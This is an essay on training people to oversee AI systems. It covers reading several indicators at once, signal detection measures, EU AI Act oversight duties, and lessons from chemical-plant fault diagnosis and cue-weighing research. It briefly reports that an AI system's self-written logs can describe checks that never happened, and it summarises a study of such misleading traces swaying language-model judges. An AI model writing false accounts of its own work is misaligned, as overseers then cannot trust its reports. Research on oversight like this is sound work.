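# Training people to monitor AI systems through several indicators at once

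## What an overseer watches and how detection is measured

Human oversight of AI means having a person, the overseer, watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. It has a role in radiology, hiring, air traffic control and software development, and European Union law will soon require it for many uses. The overseer rarely sees a fault directly and relies instead on indicators, such as a log of what the system did, a confidence figure, a test result or a chart of recent outputs. Each is a partial and sometimes misleading sign of how the system is behaving. The overseer has to read several of them together, often through long periods when nothing is wrong.

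Psychologists were already training people to identify faults from industrial control panels in the 1970s, and much of what we know about training overseers comes from that older work on automation. Those experiments still matter because human attention has changed much less than the systems have.

### One screen and its four indicators

In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a city housing office oversees an AI system that reads applications for rent support and recommends paying, refusing or asking for more documents. The clerk's screen has four panels.

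An activity log on the left lists steps with their times: opened the application, read the payslip, looked up the income limit, proposed refusal. This kind of log is good for spotting missing or repeated steps, but it cannot show whether the system read the payslip correctly. Some logs are prose that the system writes about its own work, which can describe checks that never happened. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls such an account a procedural trace and describes it as "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence".

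Each proposal has a confidence readout next to it, such as "refuse, 94%". The figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 94 in 100 outputs marked 94% are right. Even then, the clerk can't tell from the figure which outputs are wrong. A system that misreads a smudged digit may also show the same confidence in the wrong income as it would in the right one.

The third panel is a chart of output statistics, here the share of applications refused each day. It can show patterns that no single application would, such as a rise in refusals from 12% to 19% within a week or a higher refusal rate in one district than in the others. It does not show which decisions were wrong, and a rise does not prove a fault, since a newspaper article may have prompted many people above the income limit to apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that someone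 supervising a running system needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

The last panel shows a test result. Every morning the system processes fifty old applications for which the office knows the right answers, and today it got 49 right. This is the only panel that compares the system's answers with the correct ones, but the score applies only to those fifty files and others like them.

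Suppose a software update makes the system skip the second page of any payslip that arrives as a photograph. Refusals rise, but the confidence readout doesn't change, and the test still comes out at 49 of 50 because the old test files are all typed documents. The log shows one page opened instead of two. Two panels look normal and two do not. A clerk who trusts the test will probably dismiss the rise in refusals, while one who knows that the test files are all typed will check the log.

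### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to name these people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They can intervene by correcting one output, halting a process, passing a case upwards or having the system retrained. A group of psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers developed the definition after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science.

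Their list of cues an overseer might look for covers most of the clerk's screen. It includes deviations from the expected distribution of outputs, breaches of rules specific to the field, valid confidence estimates, discrepancies between the system's outputs and valid outside benchmarks, and signs that the system now works in a setting unlike the one it learned from. The word "valid" matters because an uncalibrated confidence estimate looks the same on the screen as a calibrated one.

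Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Training can help with the last two. They propose training that focuses attention on the relevant cues to help people notice information, and their proposals for helping people interpret it include feedback on past outcomes. Whoever builds the system has to make the information available. Training can't help the clerk use the number of pages the system opened if the log didn't record it.

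The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight, which covers single outputs, from systemic oversight, which covers aggregates. For example, a radiologist doing real-time oversight corrects an error in an AI-written report about one patient. A designer doing systemic oversight follows the system over many tasks, looks for drift, and eventually retrains it. Some problems, such as unequal treatment of groups, may show up only in systemic oversight, over days or weeks of data. A further layer, compliance oversight, belongs to officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. The difference between the first two matters for training because they offer very different amounts of practice. Someone who judges single outputs may see hundreds of cases in a week, while someone who watches for drift might see one real instance in a year.

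Not everyone draws the boundary so widely. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the monitoring of system performance as an extra duty that an overseer may also hold, outside oversight proper. Their main concern is what makes a particular overseer effective, and they name four conditions that together are necessary and sufficient:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work fails this condition.
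- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the system's state, the risks and the effects of each possible intervention. They need not know everything.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. Training can improve only a small part of this list. It can improve epistemic access and may help somewhat with self-control, but it can't give anyone the authority to stop a machine. Even self-control has limits that training can't remove. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot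 help wandering, and they think oversight fails there for reasons the person can't fix. They were cautious even about what training can improve, reporting that in the research available in 2024, the benefits of training overseers and of adding confidence scores to outputs were inconsistent.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

The number of faults caught is a poor measure of whether training has improved detection. The better measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century to describe how observers pick faint signals out of noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a framework for studying how people find errors in AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task.

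The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is faulty, expressed as a single number. For correct outputs, this number follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For faulty outputs, it follows the same curve centered on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The overseer flags an output when the evidence exceeds a threshold, k. F is the area under the first curve to the right of k, and H is the corresponding area under the second.

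Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves, or how different faulty and correct outputs look to this overseer. At d′ = 0 they look the same and the overseer is guessing. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, k − d′/2, which works out as:

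c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer with a positive c demands a lot of evidence before raising an alarm, and one with a negative c raises it readily.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. An overseer with H = 0.80 and F = 0.05 catches 16 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms on the 980 correct outputs. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64, d′ is about 2.49 and c about 0.40. A second overseer has the same d′ but is more suspicious, with a hit rate of 0.90. Their z(F) is z(0.90) − d′, or about −1.20, so F is roughly 0.114. They catch 18 faults and raise about 112 false alarms. A third overseer also catches 18 but keeps F at 0.05, which requires a higher d′, about 2.93.

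| Overseer | Faults caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | d′ | c | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 49 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 25% |
| More suspicious | 18 | about 112 | 2.49 | −0.04 | 14% |
| Better at telling faults apart | 18 | 49 | 2.93 | 0.18 | 27% |

Suppose the first row describes trainees before a course. If they end up in the second row, the course has made them warier without teaching them anything about faults, whereas if they end up in the third, they have become better at telling faults from normal behavior. A study that reports only catches would show the same rise in both cases, from 16 to 18.

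By being warier, the second overseer catches two more faults but raises 63 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile wherever missing a fault is worse than making about 31 needless checks. But a training programme is hardly needed to make overseers warier, since a firm memo might be enough.

Percentage correct is also a poor measure when faults are this rare. A person who never flags anything judges 98% of outputs correctly, compared with 94.7% for the first overseer and 88.6% for the suspicious one.

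These measures have weaknesses. With only 20 faults, each one changes the hit rate by five percentage points, so a trainee could move from 16 catches to 18 by luck. Experimenters therefore tend to plant far more faults than a working system would produce, and people who keep meeting faults may become readier to flag outputs than they would be at work. The formulas also assume that both bell curves have the same spread. Finally, the measures require agreement about which outputs were faulty. This is easy to reach for a misread payslip but harder for unfair outputs, because, as Langer and colleagues point out, one has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count as having detected a breach of it.

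In Chen and colleagues' experiment, counting only the errors caught would have hidden a rise in wrongful rejections. The overseers were five language models, not people. Each reviewed 19 restaurant recommendations in two versions, one that met all of a user's stated criteria and one that broke exactly one. The customer review that exposed the error was always shown, but the procedural trace varied from none at all to a detailed account that claimed to have verified the criterion at issue, falsely where the recommendation was wrong. Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught 99.3% of the wrong recommendations with no trace and 100% with the most detailed one. But the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, and across all five models each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%. Labelling each review with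 the restaurant it described reduced this effect but did not remove it.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. That seems the natural interpretation, but estimates of d′ are unreliable when the hit rate is at the ceiling, because z(H) cannot rise along with z(F). Most of the effect came from the three open-weight models, while the two frontier models barely changed. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react to a long trace in the same way.

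### Forms of training

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are domain experts, and can judge whether an output is right because they know the field, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A housing clerk is a domain expert but may need much of what an oversight expert knows.

The easiest way to supply it is conceptual instruction, which teaches how a system works, where it fails or what its indicators mean, without practice on cases. The clerk would learn that photographed documents cause trouble and that the morning test contains none. How much this helps presumably depends on how specific the instruction is. A general warning that the system makes mistakes gives people a reason to flag more outputs but doesn't help them tell which ones to flag, so in theory it should change c but not d′. Telling them about the photographs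 could raise d′, at least for that fault.

Trainees practice by judging cases and then getting feedback. Outcome feedback tells them the right answer, such as that a refusal was wrong. Cognitive feedback tells them how the indicators relate to the outcome, how they have been weighing those indicators, or how the two compare. For instance, the clerk might learn that they follow the confidence readout nine times in ten although it barely separates good refusals from bad ones. Ordinary work is a poor substitute for this practice because overseers learn the outcomes of only a lopsided sample of cases. A colleague checks each refusal the clerk flags, and the clerk hears the result, but a wrong refusal that the clerk lets through may come to light only if the applicant appeals.

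In failure exposure, the automated system actually fails during training, so trainees experience its errors instead of only hearing about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends something similar, counting training with known-wrong cases as part of an overseer's competence. It also lists authority as a principle, meaning that overriding the system should not harm the career of someone whose employer measures throughput. Without that protection, even a well-trained overseer can have good reasons to keep quiet.

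Finally, attention training teaches people where to look, how often, and how to divide their attention between the indicators and other duties. It is attractive because of two well-known failings. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events as a watch goes on. Either can ruin the performance of someone who scored a high d′ on a short test in a quiet room, so the timing and workload of a study's tests matter, as do the faults they contain. A clerk who has practised on skipped pages may be no better than before at spotting a wrong income limit, and only a test of transfer, which uses kinds of fault the trainee hasn't practised, would show this.

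### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with overseers in three places. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, covers design. A provider, meaning the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, must supply it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. There is also a psychological worry, because conceptual instruction teaches awareness, and people who know about a bias may still fail to resist it.

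The Act calls those organisations deployers, and *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, sets out their duties. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. They must also monitor the system in line with its instructions for use and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies a hit rate, a form of training or a test of competence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions that an organisation can ask itself. These include how it trains overseers to interpret outputs and explanations correctly, and what information, such as confidence scores, it gives them to guard against automation bias.

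Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, weakened that requirement. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the Act requires no standard course or certificate. The guidance still advises organisations to document what they do, because a lack of literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty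 of care.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed them. For the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and is the only one of the three that applies before 2 December 2027.

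## Diagnosing plant failures from a control panel: theory, rules and practice

The AI Act does not specify whether overseers should learn how a system works or practise on its failures. Psychologists who trained chemical plant operators compared the two approaches directly in the 1970s. An operator in a plant's control room monitors many instruments showing flows, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. When one part of the plant fails, many readings change at once, and the operator has to use the whole pattern to work out which part failed.

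Ordinary work is a poor way to learn to diagnose plant failures. Shepherd points out in *Training Process Control Skills* that crucial events are too rare to practise on, and that it is too risky to let an unskilled person make mistakes in a hazardous plant. The plant also reacts slowly, so an operator may wait hours to find out whether an action was right. Trainees therefore have to learn to choose actions from the current readings.

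### Practice on projected panels

*A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (Duncan and Shepherd, 1975) describes a way to show trainees many failures in a short time. The simulator projected life-size slides of a mock-up control panel from behind a screen, each showing the panel during one failure. The projector could jump to any slide, so the order of practice could depend on how the trainee was doing. Trainees started with a few faults and took on more as they mastered the earlier ones.

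Researchers who wanted to know which instruments an operator relied on usually covered the panel and revealed readings on request, or asked the operator to think aloud. Both methods make people report readings one at a time, although someone standing in front of a real panel may take in a pattern at a glance. Duncan and Shepherd therefore used a life-size picture that kept the panel's layout, instrument design and size, since any of these might help a person recognise a fault. Stress was harder to reproduce, because a wrong answer to a slide doesn't put anyone in danger or lose anyone their job.

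Trainees saw an average of 89 failures in 30 minutes, or about one every 20 seconds. The next day, Duncan and Shepherd tested 17 trainees on eight faults, showing each fault four times in random order. Thirteen trainees got all 32 diagnoses right and the other four made one mistake each, for a total of 540 correct answers out of 544.

These scores are remarkable for half an hour's work, but the test was narrow. Every slide showed one of the eight faults, so the trainees only had to diagnose the fault. They never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and they could not raise a false alarm. An overseer's job usually starts with noticing that something is wrong, and Shepherd later listed detection and diagnosis as separate skills that may need different training. These first results also had no comparison group, so they don't show that this practice schedule was better than any other.

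Trainees also reached their near-perfect scores in very different ways. Some said they recognised patterns of alarms, while others checked the instruments one by one, using rules of thumb about how the plant worked. Duncan and Shepherd thought that trainees used only as many features of the panel as they needed to tell the faults apart, and switched to others as the list of faults grew. Three instruments that each read either normal or abnormal can produce eight combinations, so in principle a trainee could pass a test on eight faults while ignoring the rest of the panel.

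Duncan and Shepherd saw needing only a few readings as an advantage, because it should help people cope better under stress. But it is a disadvantage when a ninth fault occurs, because the readings that distinguish the eight known faults may be irrelevant to the new one. A test that only repeats the practised faults cannot reveal this problem.

### Theory, rules and new faults

*Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan, 1977) compared three ways of preparing trainees. All three groups practised diagnosing failures from the panel. One group had only this practice, another also heard an explanation of how the plant worked (conceptual instruction), and the third learned diagnostic rules of thumb for searching the panel.

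The three groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. The trainees with rules did best on faults that none of them had seen before, while those who had heard how the plant worked did no better than those who had only practised. If the trainees had been tested only on practised faults, what they were taught would have seemed to make no difference.

Several other process-control experiments between the 1960s and the 1980s also found that teaching operators the underlying principles did not improve their performance, and in some cases made it worse. Plants went on teaching theory anyway. Shepherd suggests this was because the material is easy to produce, by simplifying the physics and chemistry behind the plant's design, and easy to teach in a classroom.

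Marshall, Scanlon, Shepherd and Duncan turned the rules into a training programme for large continuous plants in 1981. According to Shepherd's later description, operators usually needed between five and ten rules. He gives three examples:

- The location rule: scan the display to find where the disturbance is. Effects usually travel forward with the flow of material, so the fault is probably near the abnormal reading that is furthest upstream.
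- The control rule: check whether the automatic controls in that area are working properly.
- The blockage rule: if they are, a high level in a vessel together with a low flow in the pipe leaving it means that something is obstructing the pipe.

The programme still taught theory, because a trainee can't look upstream without knowing which way the material flows, or judge a control loop without knowing what it is supposed to do. Trainees learned how control loops work and how the units of the plant connect, but they learned each piece for a rule they were about to use. After learning the location rule, they practised finding the disturbed area, and they moved on to the control rule only once they could do that. Shepherd objects to the common practice of teaching a block of classroom theory and giving trainees a short spell on a simulator later.

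### A blocked pipe on a panel of five readings

A small invented plant shows why rules might transfer to a new fault when theory doesn't. A pump feeds liquid through a heater into a vessel, and the liquid leaves through an outlet valve and a pipe. A controller opens the valve when the level in the vessel rises and closes it when the level falls. The panel has five readings, listed here in the order of the flow. Trainees practise the first three faults and see the blocked pipe only in the test.

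| Reading | Feed pump fails | Heater fails | Outlet valve sticks nearly shut | Outlet pipe blocks (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow | low | normal | normal | normal |
| Temperature after heater | high | low | normal | normal |
| Level in vessel | low | normal | high | high |
| Opening of outlet valve | nearly shut | normal | nearly shut | wide open |
| Flow in outlet pipe | low | normal | low | low |

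A trainee who has only practised can diagnose all three practised faults from the temperature alone. A high temperature means the pump has failed, a low one means the heater has failed, and a normal one means the valve has stuck. When the pipe blocks, the temperature is also normal, so the trainee blames the valve. Memorising all five readings would help only a little, because four of them are the same for a blocked pipe as for a stuck valve.

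A trainee who has been told how the plant works knows enough to diagnose a fault, but has not been told where to begin. They have to think of a possible fault, such as a blocked pipe, work out how it would affect each reading, and then repeat this for other faults to see whether one fits better. This is manageable with five readings but much harder with a whole wall of them.

A trainee using the rules follows the flow and finds that the first abnormal reading is the level in the vessel. The level is high, so a working controller should have opened the valve. It has, so the control is fine. A high level and a low flow in the outlet pipe, with the control working, indicate an obstruction. The trainee never practised this fault but identified it by asking the same questions that would have identified the stuck valve. With the stuck valve, the check on the controller would have failed.

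*Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986), the report of a Nordic project on reactor operators, distinguishes symptomatic from topographic search. In a symptomatic search, the operator compares the readings with a library of known failure patterns. This is quick for familiar patterns but works only for those in the library. In a topographic search, the operator compares the plant with its normal behavior and gradually narrows down the area where the two differ. This takes more observations, because each one is judged only as good or bad. However, it requires knowledge of normal operation but not of the fault, so unknown faults and several faults at once disrupt it less. Operators can also imagine a fault, predict its symptoms from a model of the plant and compare them with the readings. The report rates this method as demanding on both memory and reasoning.

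The three groups in the 1977 experiment may have differed in this way. Trainees who had only practice may have relied more on recognition, those taught theory on imagining faults, and those given rules on topographic search. This is an inference from their scores, and trainees in 1975 reported a variety of methods, which suggests that no group was uniform.

Rules have gaps too. The location rule can mislead in a plant that pipes material back to an earlier stage, because symptoms then travel backwards as well as forwards. None of the three rules allows for a faulty instrument. Suppose the level gauge in the invented plant sticks at "high". The controller opens the valve wide and drains the vessel, after which the outlet flow returns to normal. The rules lead the trainee to the vessel, where the control seems to be working and there is no sign of a blockage, but they give no further help in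 finding the fault.

Rules have not always worked better than theory, either. In a later fault-finding experiment, trainees who learned a technical account of the plant did better than trainees who learned diagnostic heuristics (rules of thumb) when the new faults belonged to categories they had practised. Neither group could solve new faults from other categories. So it matters how similar an unpractised fault is to the practised ones. If trainees have practised on a stuck valve, diagnosing a blocked pipe, which is a similar fault, is little evidence that they could diagnose an unrelated kind.

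### Getting trainees to use the rules

People who know the rules may still not use them. Recognising patterns is quicker than searching step by step and just as accurate on practised faults, so trainees who are told only whether each answer was right have little reason to search. Shepherd therefore considers practice at diagnosis insufficient on its own.

His remedy is to hide every reading until the trainee asks for it. The instructor, or a computer program, can then see from the requests whether the trainee located the disturbance first and checked the controls before naming a fault, and can correct the method as well as the answer. This is a form of cognitive feedback. Duncan and Shepherd had criticised a similar technique in 1975 because it made people take in readings one at a time. That is a serious flaw when studying how operators naturally think, but it is useful for teaching them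 to search in a set order.

The same method would be easy to apply to the housing clerk from the previous section. A training program could hide each of the four panels until the clerk opened it. If the clerk reached the right verdict after opening only the confidence readout, the clerk would learn that the verdict was right but the check was inadequate.

In another experiment, researchers redesigned the plant's graphical display so that its appearance and movement reflected a diagnostic strategy. Trainees who learned plant theory and practised on this display diagnosed faults more accurately during training than any other group, including one that had learned both theory and heuristics. Six weeks later, they had retained their skill better than trainees who had learned the same theory on a conventional display. They also did better than the heuristics group on unfamiliar faults, but the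 difference was not statistically significant. Theory may therefore be more useful when the display shows people how to apply it.

### Unfamiliar faults, noise and other duties

Duncan and Shepherd's trainees only had to diagnose faults, whereas a working operator also has to keep the plant stable, answer alarms and record readings. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, tested operators under conditions closer to real work, using a computer simulation of a spacecraft's air supply. Two groups trained for six hours, one mainly on understanding the system and the other mainly on following procedures. Both groups then ran the simulation for three hours, with familiar and unfamiliar faults and with loud noise during the middle hour.

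The operators who had learned how the system worked were better at the main task of controlling it, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. Those who had learned procedures were better at lower-priority tasks, and noise impaired their performance on those tasks less. Hockey and colleagues concluded that training for safety-critical work should develop both kinds of skill.

This result qualifies that of the 1977 experiment. Knowledge of the system helped most with the faults that were supposed to need rules, which suggests that theory can help with new faults if people have enough time to learn to use it. Six hours of training built around the system is a much more serious attempt to teach understanding than a short account of how a plant works. The 2007 experiment doesn't show that theory is better than diagnostic rules, because neither group learned such rules. A diagnostic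 rule guides a search whose result nobody knows in advance. Procedures list steps in a fixed order for situations that somebody has foreseen, so it is not surprising that they did poorly with unforeseen ones.

Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues came closer to testing rules directly in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008). They trained 39 trainee operators, aged 16 to 22, from Swiss chemical companies on the same simulation for about four hours. Everyone learned the standard procedures and practised five faults. For 25 minutes of that time, 19 of the trainees learned and practised six general rules for diagnosing faults and controlling the system, while the other 20 heard how the European space programme selects astronauts. A week later, all of them worked through a 70-minute session with three of the practised faults, three similar new ones and two complex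 ones. The complex faults could not be repaired, and the most obvious way of controlling them was unavailable.

The trainees who had learned the rules diagnosed faults better, an impressive gain from 25 minutes of training. However, they were more tired and did worse on their secondary tasks, which were acknowledging alarms and recording the level of the oxygen tanks every three minutes. The design isolates the effect of the rules well because both groups had the same procedures and the same amount of training, but the experiment was small, with eight faults per person. Earlier studies that Sauer and colleagues reviewed also had mixed results. In one, rules made people work more systematically but didn't improve their control of the system.

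In both experiments, the better people were at the main task or at diagnosis, the worse they did at their other duties, whether they had learned about the system or learned general rules. This is plausibly because working through a problem takes more attention than recognising a pattern or following a list. If so, Duncan and Shepherd were right that relying on a few readings makes diagnosis more robust under stress, but that method fails on new faults. Employers who train overseers to investigate properly should expect to give them fewer other duties.

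### From a chemical plant to an AI system

The panel experiments also made trainees look more capable than they would be in a real plant, because a still picture shows a fault whose symptoms have already appeared, while a real fault develops over time. Goodstein warns that a disturbance that has just begun may not yet have affected all the readings, and operators may jump to conclusions from an incomplete pattern. Shepherd accepted this limit of still pictures and recommended that trainees move to a full simulator once they had learned the rules. An overseer who follows an AI system's output statistics has the same difficulty, except that the pattern develops over days or weeks.

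Part of the search strategy carries over well to AI. When refusals rise at the housing office, the clerk can search the log for the earliest step that differs from normal, and will find the skipped page even without having seen that fault before. But the method only finds faults that show up in the log. If the system misreads a digit, every recorded step looks normal, and the clerk can't trace the error through the language model the way a plant operator can follow a pipe.

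A chemical plant also changes little from year to year, so a trainer can list its likely faults and an operator has to learn its normal behaviour only once. A software update can change an AI system's likely faults and normal behaviour overnight. Memorised failure patterns are the most likely to become outdated, because an update may remove old faults and introduce new ones. A clerk who looks for faults by comparing the system with its normal behaviour can keep using that method, but someone has to work out what is normal after each update.

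## Learning to weigh several uncertain indicators

Each fault in the invented plant produced its own pattern of readings, so a trainee who read the panel correctly could identify the fault with certainty. An AI system's indicators are rarely that dependable. Confidence may be low on a correct output and high on a wrong one, and refusals may rise for harmless reasons. The overseer has to decide how much weight to give each indicator, and even sensible weights can lead to the wrong conclusion in a particular case.

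### Predicting an outcome from imperfect cues

Psychologists have studied this skill since the 1950s with a task called multiple-cue probability learning. A person looks at several cues, predicts an outcome, and usually then finds out the actual outcome, often for a hundred trials or more. The cues might be a student's scores on several tests, and the outcome the student's final grade. Some cues predict better than others, none is always right, and the person has to work out how much to trust each one. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this task and its simpler one-cue version. The first multiple-cue study, by Smedslund in 1955, found that people learned slowly and inefficiently, and that they differed a great deal.

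The laboratory task tests how people weigh cues but leaves out most of an overseer's job. The cues are in plain view, so participants don't have to remember to check them. Every trial calls for a judgement, so they don't have to stay alert through long uneventful periods, and they have no other duties. People who weigh cues badly under these conditions are unlikely to do better at work, but those who weigh them well may still miss faults at work because they aren't looking.

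### The lens model equation

Researchers usually analyse the task with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. The Brunswik Society (2025) compares cues to a lens through which a person views something they can't observe directly. One side of the lens is how the cues relate to the true outcome, and the other is how they relate to the person's judgement.

The researcher fits an equation to each side, giving every cue a weight and adding up the results. The first equation contains the weights that best predict the outcomes. The second contains the weights that best predict the person's judgements, which are in effect the weights the person uses, whether or not they could state them. In 1964 Tucker showed how the two sides together determine accuracy:

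r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

All five terms are correlations:

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the true outcomes. This is the measure of accuracy.
- R_e, predictability, is the correlation between the true outcomes and the first equation's predictions. It shows how much the cues reveal when someone weighs them in the best way.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the second equation's predictions. It drops when the person judges similar cases differently.
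- G, matching, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is 1 when the person weighs the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive when the person picks up on something useful that the equations miss, such as a cue the researcher didn't record.

Suppose the housing clerk uses the indicators on the screen to estimate how far the AI system has misjudged each applicant's income. The indicators are good (R_e = 0.90), but the clerk relies too much on the confidence readout (G = 0.70) and is somewhat erratic (R_s = 0.80). With C = 0, the second half of the equation is zero, and accuracy is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.50.

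| Clerk | G | R_s | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Steadier, same weights | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Better weights, equally erratic | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Better weights and steadier | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Perfect use of these indicators | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A course that teaches the right weights but gives no practice in applying them might get the clerk no further than 0.68. To get past 0.90, the clerk would need better indicators or knowledge that isn't on the screen.

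Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined the results of 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 gives 249 tasks.) On average, predictability was 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and accuracy 0.55. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues but 0.71 with more than three, which is a concern for anyone designing a screen with many indicators. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* reports a lower average accuracy of 0.42, across 29 studies and 1,032 people.

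Inconsistency probably comes from how people combine cues. According to *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a common explanation is that people hold fairly definite beliefs about what each cue means, for example that fever suggests pneumonia, but combine the cues by informal impression instead of a formula. The same cues can then lead to different answers on different days.

A formula applies its weights consistently. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that people's average accuracy would have been 0.64 instead of 0.55 if they had applied their own weights with perfect consistency. An interface could therefore help by combining the indicators into one score, even with imperfect weights. The gain from consistency was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts' C was also much higher, at 0.17 against 0.03, which suggests that they were using information missing from the equations. A combined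 score would probably help a new clerk more than one who knows the district and notices that an employer's name looks odd.

The equation works for any judge whose answers can be compared with the truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies it to language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a message. In one set of short chats, 15 cues, such as word length and the number of adjectives, predicted authorship moderately well (R_e = 0.56). Matching ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced it from 0.83 to 0.26 in one model and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in another. After post-training, several models treated long words as a sign of AI, although the human messages in these chats contained more of them.

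### How much extra indicators add

More indicators should make faults easier to detect, but the gain depends on whether the indicators make the same errors. Suppose three indicators each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1, so that the evidence from each averages 0 for correct outputs and 1 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If an overseer adds up the three, the total averages 0 for correct outputs and 3 for faulty ones. If the indicators' errors are independent, their variances add up to 3, so the total has a standard deviation of √3 and a sensitivity of 3/√3, or about 1.73.

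When the errors are correlated, the total varies more and sensitivity falls. If every pair has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of the total is 3 + 6ρ:

d′ = 3/√(3 + 6ρ)

| Correlation between the indicators' errors | Combined d′ | Hit rate when the false alarm rate equals the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 69% |

When the indicators have a correlation of 0.8, adding a second and third raises the hit rate by a total of only about one percentage point. An AI system's indicators could easily be this correlated. A confidence readout and a log the system writes about its own work may both reflect the same misreading, so their agreement is weak evidence that the output is right.

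People can notice such overlap and still fail to adjust the cues' weights for it. Holzworth summarises two experiments by Armelius and Armelius in which people weighted each cue by how well it predicted the outcome on its own. One experiment had 64 students and used correlations between cues of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. In the other, people who had learned a task with overlapping cues could reproduce the overlap quite accurately.

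A useless indicator can do harm. If three independent indicators have d′ values of 2, 1 and 0, someone who weighs them in proportion to their d′ achieves a combined d′ of √(2² + 1² + 0²), or about 2.24. Someone who weighs all three equally achieves only 1.73, which is worse than using the best one alone. According to Holzworth, Castellan found a similar effect in 1973 with 595 students. Irrelevant cues made their predictions worse, and the effect had shrunk but not disappeared after 400 trials. Designers therefore have good reason to remove panels that don't help detect faults.

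### Why outcome feedback teaches slowly

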